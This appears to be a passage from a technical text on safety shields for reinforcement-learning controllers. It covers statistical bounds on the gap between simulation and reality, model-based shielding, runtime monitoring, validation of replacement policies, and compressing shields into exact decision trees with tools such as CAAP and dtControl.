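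Suppose the designer has 999 independent pairs of this kind and sets $e$ to the largest difference. A new pair is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so its difference exceeds $e$ with probability at most 0.1%. This is a conformal bound, and the probability is over the random choice of all 1,000 pairs. The scenario approach gives a stronger guarantee. With 6,905 pairs, the designer can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of new pairs will exceed the largest difference found.

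Both bounds apply to single steps. If 0.1% of steps exceeded $e$, a run of 1,200 decisions would exceed it 1.2 times on average. It is better to record the largest difference in each of 999 whole runs, because a new run then has a 99.9% probability of staying within the overall maximum at every step. For runs of 120 seconds, this takes about 33 hours on the plant.

The new run must still come from the same conditions. These can change with wear, temperature, a new floor, or retraining the agent under a shield rebuilt with the new $e$. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a method that could tell environments apart by measuring the gap between a simulator and a walking robot. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) found a bound on the gap that holds with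 at least a given probability, added it to the model as uncertainty, and used the resulting model to design and verify a controller. They tried this on a quadruped and on the Robotarium, a testbed of small wheeled robots.

### Extending the bound to untested states

Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, let the bound vary with the state $x$ and the input $u$. If $f$ is the simple model, the next state lies in

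$$f(x,u) + [-\gamma(x,u),\ \gamma(x,u)].$$

One study compared a simple model of a wheeled robot with Gazebo, a detailed physics simulator that stood in for the real robot. It used a neural network to bound the gap between the two at sampled states and inputs, then added a Lipschitz margin for the points in between. The network's bound was at most 0.11 in one coordinate and 0.08 in the other. The reported constants give a margin of about 0.2, so most of the total bound comes from the margin for untested points. The robot moves at most 0.3 along each axis per step. In Gazebo, a controller designed without the gap bound $\gamma$ drove the robot into an obstacle, while one designed with it reached the target.

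Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extended the idea to simulators with random outcomes. Their main test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They

1. ran Gazebo 1,000 times for 0.01 seconds from each sampled state and input, and averaged the end states,
2. fitted a linear function $\gamma$ that was at least as large as every difference between these averages and the simple model,
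3. added margins for sampling error and for the states in between, and
4. computed a controller for the enlarged model with SCOTS, a tool that builds a finite abstraction on a grid.

An earlier controller, whose gap function ignored randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 Gazebo runs. The new one had no collisions in 1,000 runs, and all runs began from the same state. Under those conditions, the exact interval from the previous section puts the new controller's collision probability below 0.53% with 99% confidence. Data collection took 8.7 hours.

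The collision counts are better evidence than the theorem. The theorem guarantees with 95.95% probability that the expected trajectory is safe, but individual runs can hit an obstacle that the average path avoids. The proof also takes an inequality that holds for one state and input at a time and applies it as if it held for all of them at once.

The size of $\gamma$ is also a problem. In 0.01 seconds the robot can move at most 0.01, but the reported bounds allow an error of about 0.11 in each position coordinate. An opponent who could use this whole range at every step could push the robot into any obstacle, so no controller should win the game. Sangeerth and colleagues don't detail how they computed the controller, so it is unclear how they used the enlargement. They leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

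### Learning the model while running

The agent can learn a model from its own experience and use it to check actions, instead of correcting a fixed simulator. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, trained a neural network to predict the future from camera images. Before each action, their program samples possible futures from this network. If too many of them contain a violation, a separate safe policy takes over.

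They bound the error $\varepsilon$ in the estimated probability of staying safe for $n$ steps. The bound requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the learned distribution of next states is from the true one, to be at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the predicted probabilities are then off by at most $\varepsilon/(2n)$ per step, or $\varepsilon/2$ over $n$ steps. Sampling accounts for the other $\varepsilon/2$ with confidence $1-\delta$ if the number of sampled futures is at least

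$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 1,060 futures. Over 20 steps, the divergence must be at most 0.0000125 in every state, which a designer can hardly check from data. If the plant can jump to states that have zero probability in the model, the divergence is infinite. In one navigation task, the three versions of the method had between about 9,400 and 13,900 violations in a million frames, compared with about 25,000 for the baseline. The method roughly halved violations but was far from eliminating them.

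*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a later method by the same researchers that relies on more prior knowledge. The designer must already have a backup controller and a region where this controller can keep the system forever. The agent learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose predictions have a margin of uncertainty that widens where data are scarce. Before each action, the program predicts a range of states for that action and for each of the $N$ steps of the backup controller that would follow. It permits the action only if every range is safe and the last one lies inside the backup region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

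If step $t$ has a risk of at most $\varepsilon_t$, the total risk is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 1,000 steps with a risk of at most 0.0001 each guarantee a safety probability of at least 90%. This bound requires the learned uncertainty to be accurate, the predictions to be nearly Gaussian, and the dynamics to have a Lipschitz constant, which the bouncing ball's dynamics lack.

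At the end of training, the measured probability of safety was 100% in all ten test tasks, but the agent had some accidents early in training because the model's uncertainty was not yet accurate. In the Hopper test, the backup controller took over at every step, so the robot stayed upright but earned nothing for moving forward. The designer also has to find the backup region before learning starts. For Hopper, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller from the simulator's own dynamics, which brings back the problem of a simulator that differs from the real system.

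### Monitoring the plant

However the designer builds the shield, the controller can keep checking for transitions missing from the table, as the designer did during testing. It needs the full table for this, since the shield lists only the allowed actions. To avoid false alarms from measurement error, the controller should log a transition as new only if no pair of states consistent with the two measurements would give a transition in the table. It should also compare the new state with the simulator's prediction, because the model error can exceed $e$ even when the transition is in the table.

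The designer should decide in advance what each event triggers. For the ball, the rules could be as follows.

| Event | Immediate response | Later response |
|---|---|---|
| The new cell is safe but missing from the table | Continue | Add the successor and solve the game again |
| The state is in a deleted cell, or no action is allowed | Use the fallback rule | Stop using the shield until the cause is known and the shield has been rebuilt |
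| The model error exceeds $e$ | Continue if the state is safe | Rebuild if this happens in two of the last 100 runs |
| A sensor reading is missing or physically impossible | Use the fallback rule | Repair the sensor, or rebuild with a larger $d$ |

Könighofer and colleagues give braking and landing as examples of fallback actions. The limit of two runs in 100 suits a bound that at most 0.1% of runs should exceed. If the true rate is no higher than that and runs are independent, the chance that two or more of 100 runs exceed the bound is less than 0.5%.

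Adding a missing successor corrects the table for only one cell and action. If the successor is missing because the simulator uses a wrong damping factor, the same error affects every cell from which the ball can bounce. The designer should then correct the simulator and recompute the whole table, rather than add missing successors one by one as they are observed on the real system.

Monitoring helps only if the warning comes early enough. In the six-cell example, the missing transition leads straight to an unsafe cell, so the warning and the accident come at the same time.

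### Replacing the controller

After a rebuild, the designer needs evidence that the new agent is safe on the plant before it takes over. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test a new policy using only runs of the old one, which must be safe. Their method, Dejavu, weights the costs in each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. It uses these weighted costs to compute an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost, and the new policy takes over only if that limit is low enough. A poor simulator can lengthen the test but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

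The guarantee covers any number of updates. The simplest version divides a total error probability $\alpha$ into $\alpha/2$ for the first test, $\alpha/6$ for the second, $\alpha/12$ for the third and so on, which adds up to $\alpha$. The guarantee limits only the average cost, so individual runs may still end in accidents.

Long runs can also make the weights very large. If the new policy is 1% more likely to choose each recorded action, the weight after 1,200 decisions is about 150,000. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights, and their guarantee assumes that the true weights never exceed the cap.

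The old policy must also have had some chance of choosing every action the new one might take. An agent under the old shield never took the actions that shield forbade, so its runs provide no evidence about them. The test therefore suits a rebuilt shield that is stricter than the old one, but it cannot be used to approve an agent that takes newly allowed actions.

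## Storing the shield as a decision tree

A finished shield is a table with one entry per cell. Coshy's grid for the ball has 1,430,000 cells, so with one bit per action the table takes about 360 kilobytes. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021) write in *dtControl 2.0* that embedded devices may have only a few kilobytes of memory. An engineer also can't check a million entries by reading them. But most neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so a program can store a block of cells as one entry.

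A decision tree finds the allowed actions for a state through a series of comparisons. Each inner node compares one state variable with a number, as in $v < 3.2$, and each leaf holds a set of allowed actions. To look up a state, the controller starts at the top node and goes left if the comparison is true and right if it is false, until it reaches a leaf.

### Growing boxes from single cells

Brorholt and colleagues wrote a program called CAAP (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings) to compress Coshy's shields. It is separate from UPPAAL, so the user saves the shield to a file, runs CAAP and loads the result. At first, every cell is a region of its own. CAAP then

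1. picks the lowest region that no finished box covers, and makes it the new box,
2. chooses a dimension at random and extends the upper side of the box to the next grid line,
3. keeps the extension if the box satisfies the three rules below, and otherwise undoes it and stops extending the box in that dimension,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the box cannot grow in any dimension, which finishes it, and
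5. returns to step 1 until finished boxes cover the whole grid.

The rules are:

- All cells in the box have the same set of allowed actions.
- The box does not overlap a finished box.
- If the box covers part of another region, the rest of that region is still a single box.

The last rule ensures that a new box never increases the number of regions. No extension can break this rule while all regions are single cells, because the sides of a box follow the grid lines. The rule matters when the input already contains larger regions. If an extension breaks only this rule, CAAP tries to repair the extension by moving the same side of the box further, to the far side of the region it cuts.

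### An example with nine cells

Suppose a shield for two variables $x$ and $y$ has nine safe cells. Some allow only *hit*, and the others allow both *hit* and *nohit*.

| | $0 \le x < 1$ | $1 \le x < 2$ | $2 \le x < 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \le y < 3$ | both | both | both |
| $1 \le y < 2$ | *hit* | both | *hit* |
| $0 \le y < 1$ | *hit* | both | *hit* |

CAAP starts in the lower left corner. That box can grow upwards by only one cell because the top row allows both actions. The next box starts at the bottom of the middle column and grows to the top. The box in the lower right corner grows by one cell, like the first. The two top corners remain, and they cannot merge because the finished middle column lies between them, so CAAP ends with five boxes.

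Four boxes would be enough, one for the whole top row and three for the columns below it. CAAP misses this solution because it finishes each box before it considers the next. Different random choices would not help, since no box can grow in more than one dimension. CAAP would keep the top row if it were already a single region in the input. Extending the middle column to the top would cut that row into two separate cells, which the last rule forbids.

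The repair step is another reason the result may not be the smallest possible. It extends the box in only one dimension, although extending it in two dimensions at once might produce a larger box that satisfies all the rules. Brorholt and colleagues chose this limit to avoid a combinatorial explosion.

### From boxes to a tree

Searching a list of boxes takes too long while the machine is running, so the last step turns the list into a tree. The program looks for a comparison that cuts few boxes and leaves about half of them on each side, then repeats this on each side. For the five boxes in the example, the top node tests $x < 1$, the next one tests $x < 2$, and the two outer columns each need a test of $y < 2$. The tree has four inner nodes and five leaves, one for each box.

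Some arrangements of boxes do not fit any tree, because the top comparison divides the whole state space. For example, in a three-by-three square of cells, four boxes of two cells each can surround the center cell like the blades of a pinwheel. Every grid line through the square cuts one of the boxes, so a tree for the five boxes needs at least six leaves. Brorholt and colleagues found the number of extra leaves negligible compared with the number that merging removes. They also run CAAP again on the finished tree, since new random choices may merge more regions. Most of the reduction comes from the first run, and the tree's size usually stabilizes after a few runs.

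### How much CAAP saves

Brorholt and colleagues report these results for four shields.

| Model | Cells | Regions | Cells per region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s |

A single box can cover all the ball's cells in *Stop*, which make up half the grid. Many of the other regions probably lie along curved edges. One such edge is the parabola below which the ball can no longer climb to 4 m. It crosses 200 rows of cells on each side and moves to a new column in every row, so this edge alone needs hundreds of boxes.

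A tree saves less memory than one might expect from the table, because a node takes up more space than a cell. A tree with 2,972 leaves has 5,943 nodes. At 8 bytes per node, its size is about 48 kilobytes, and the original table is 7.5 times as large. For the energy grid, which CAAP reduces from 1,300 cells to 79 regions, the plain table is only 325 bytes, and a tree would probably be larger. Looking up a state also takes longer in a tree. With 2,972 leaves, some states need at least 12 comparisons, whereas a grid lookup computes the cell directly.

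In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues used an earlier reduction technique on their transformed grids. The satellite's shield needed a tree of 4,913 nodes on the ordinary grid but only 544 on the grid of angle and distance, so a good choice of coordinates also makes the tree smaller.

### Exact and approximate trees

In machine learning, a decision tree usually fits its data only approximately so that it also works on new data. A leaf that contains cells with different action sets usually takes the set that most of them share. This is dangerous for a shield. If 99 cells in a leaf allow *nohit* and one does not, the tree allows *nohit* in all 100. Leaves with mixed action sets also tend to lie along the edge of the safe set, where a wrong action does the most harm.

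A decision tree must represent a shield exactly, because allowing even one extra action may be fatal. Approximation is acceptable for some other purposes. For example, *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses trees for strategies that may fall short of the best possible result by a small amount $\varepsilon$.

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, therefore require a perfect fit. Their program gives each set of actions its own label and keeps splitting the table until every leaf has only one label. To choose a comparison, it measures how mixed the labels on each side are by their entropy,

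$$-\sum_u p_u \log_2 p_u,$$

where $p_u$ is the share of entries with label $u$. It then picks the comparison with the lowest total entropy. In the nine-cell example, $y < 2$ gives a total of 0.92, while every other comparison gives 1.84. The program therefore separates the top row first and ends up with four leaves, one fewer than CAAP. Brorholt and colleagues describe earlier tree-based work, including dtControl, as approximate, but dtControl's basic method is exact. They give sizes only for CAAP, so it is unclear which program would do better on the ball.

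dtControl can also compare weighted sums of variables with a number, and version 2.0 accepts formulas from the user. The largest saving came in a cruise control model, where a car must follow another without hitting it. The original table took up 418 megabytes. An exact tree that tested one variable at a time had 987 nodes, while one with formulas based on the equations of motion had 11 and allowed all the same actions.

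Formulas like these may draw a slanted or curved line through the middle of a cell, but the program fits the tree to only one point per cell. The controller should therefore replace each measured state with its cell's point before using the tree. Otherwise, the tree may allow actions in part of a cell that the table forbids there. The designer can check the tree by comparing its result at every cell's point with the table.

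### Leaving out allowed actions

A tree can be much smaller if it may forbid some actions that the table allows. Let $\nu(C)$ be the actions that the table allows in a safe cell $C$, and $\nu'(C)$ those that the tree allows. The game's guarantee still holds if

$$\emptyset \ne \nu'(C) \subseteq \nu(C) \quad \text{for every safe cell } C,$$

because every run under $\nu'$ is also a run under $\nu$. The tree must never add an action. This argument covers only safety. If a strategy also has to reach a target, removing actions could leave only one that keeps the system where it is.

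All nine cells in the example allow *hit*, so a single leaf that allows only *hit* would be a valid shield. The player would then have to hit at every decision and take a penalty each time. Similarly, allowing only one action per state in the cruise control model reduced the tree to three nodes, but the car slowed to its minimum speed. It never hit the car in front, but it did not stay close to it either.

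The next table gives the number of leaves that Ashok and colleagues reported in 2020 for trees that test one variable at a time. For the smaller trees, they kept only the most common allowed action in the part of the lookup table the program was splitting.

| System | Table entries | Leaves, exact tree | Leaves, one action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
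| DC-DC voltage converter | 593,089 | 136 | 5 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |

Version 2.0 improves on this by favouring comparisons that keep entries that share an action on the same side. It reduced the converter's tree from five leaves to three.

A designer who shrinks the tree by removing actions should do so before training the agent. In *SOS*, Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) merged leaves of the tree for a permissive shield, keeping only the actions that every state in the merged leaf allowed, and then trained the agent under the smaller shield. Merging leaves after training would be unsafe, because a trained strategy has only one action per state and two merged leaves may have none in common. For another version of the cruise control problem, an exact tree of the trained strategy had 2,713 nodes, compared with almost 6 million entries in the original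 list. Shrinking the shield first reduced the tree to 1,247 nodes, but the car kept a larger distance from the car in front.

Deleted cells need a label of their own. If a designer left them out of the input because dtControl expects at least one action for every state, the tree would still return a leaf for states in those cells, and that leaf would allow some action. If a gap in the table let a run enter a deleted cell, the controller would follow the tree instead of using its fallback rule. CAAP avoids this problem because it treats the empty set of actions like any other set.

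### Searching for the smallest tree

Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all tables. *MurTree* (Demirović, Lukina and colleagues, 2020) finds the tree with the fewest errors among all trees within a given depth and number of nodes. For a shield, the designer would have to raise these limits until the tree made no errors. MurTree can handle tens of thousands of entries, which might be enough for the random walk but not for the ball. It also needs a list of possible comparisons in advance, and the ball's grid has 1,849 of them, one for each line between cells. Other methods search directly for the smallest tree without errors, but some use only a sample of the data to save time, so their trees may be wrong about cells outside the sample.

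*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) finds a tree without building a table. The program runs candidate trees in a deterministic black-box simulator and keeps the one that performs best. It can rule out many trees without running them. Suppose a tree tests $s \ge 1$, and the smallest value of $s$ that passed this test during the run was 2.3. Testing $s \ge 2$ instead would lead to the same run, so the program skips it and tries $s \ge 3$ next. For a cart that balances a pole, this cut the number of trees it had to run from 2.2 million to 49,000.

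The result is the best tree for the chosen comparisons, but only for the starting states in the search and up to a fixed number of steps. Each leaf holds a single action, so the tree gives the agent no choice and is not a shield. The search also grows exponentially with the size of the tree. With the ball's 1,849 comparisons and two actions, there are about 100 billion trees of any one shape with three inner nodes. An exact tree for CAAP's 2,972 regions needs at least 2,971 inner nodes.

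### What inspecting a tree can reveal

A small tree can reveal mistakes in the model and show which sensors are unnecessary. In 2020, Ashok and colleagues found an error in their model after noticing that their cruise control tree made the car slow down when the car in front was far away. The tree for the ten heated rooms tested the temperature in only two, so the building needed two sensors instead of ten.

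Sampling errors may show up as isolated cells. If one cell allows *nohit* but all the cells around it are deleted, and nearby states behave alike, the simulations probably missed a transition from that cell. The cell can't merge with its neighbours, so it remains a box of one cell. A program can list all such boxes and simulate from more points in them. A single deleted cell in a permissive area is also worth checking, because the simulations may have found a rare, dangerous successor there and missed it in the surrounding cells. In a system with jumps, though, an isolated cell may be correct.

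The designer should inspect the exact tree before removing any actions. If a cell wrongly allows *nohit* and its neighbours allow only *hit*, keeping only *hit* there hides the evidence of the missed transition.

An exact tree reproduces every error in the table, and many of these errors are not visible in the tree. In the six-cell example, the shield sampled with $n = 3$ allows only *hold* from 1 to 3, both actions from 3 to 5, and no actions elsewhere. Its tree needs three comparisons, $x < 1$, $x < 3$ and $x < 5$. The tree looks plausible, but every run under this shield ends in an accident. The correct tree is a single leaf with no allowed actions.
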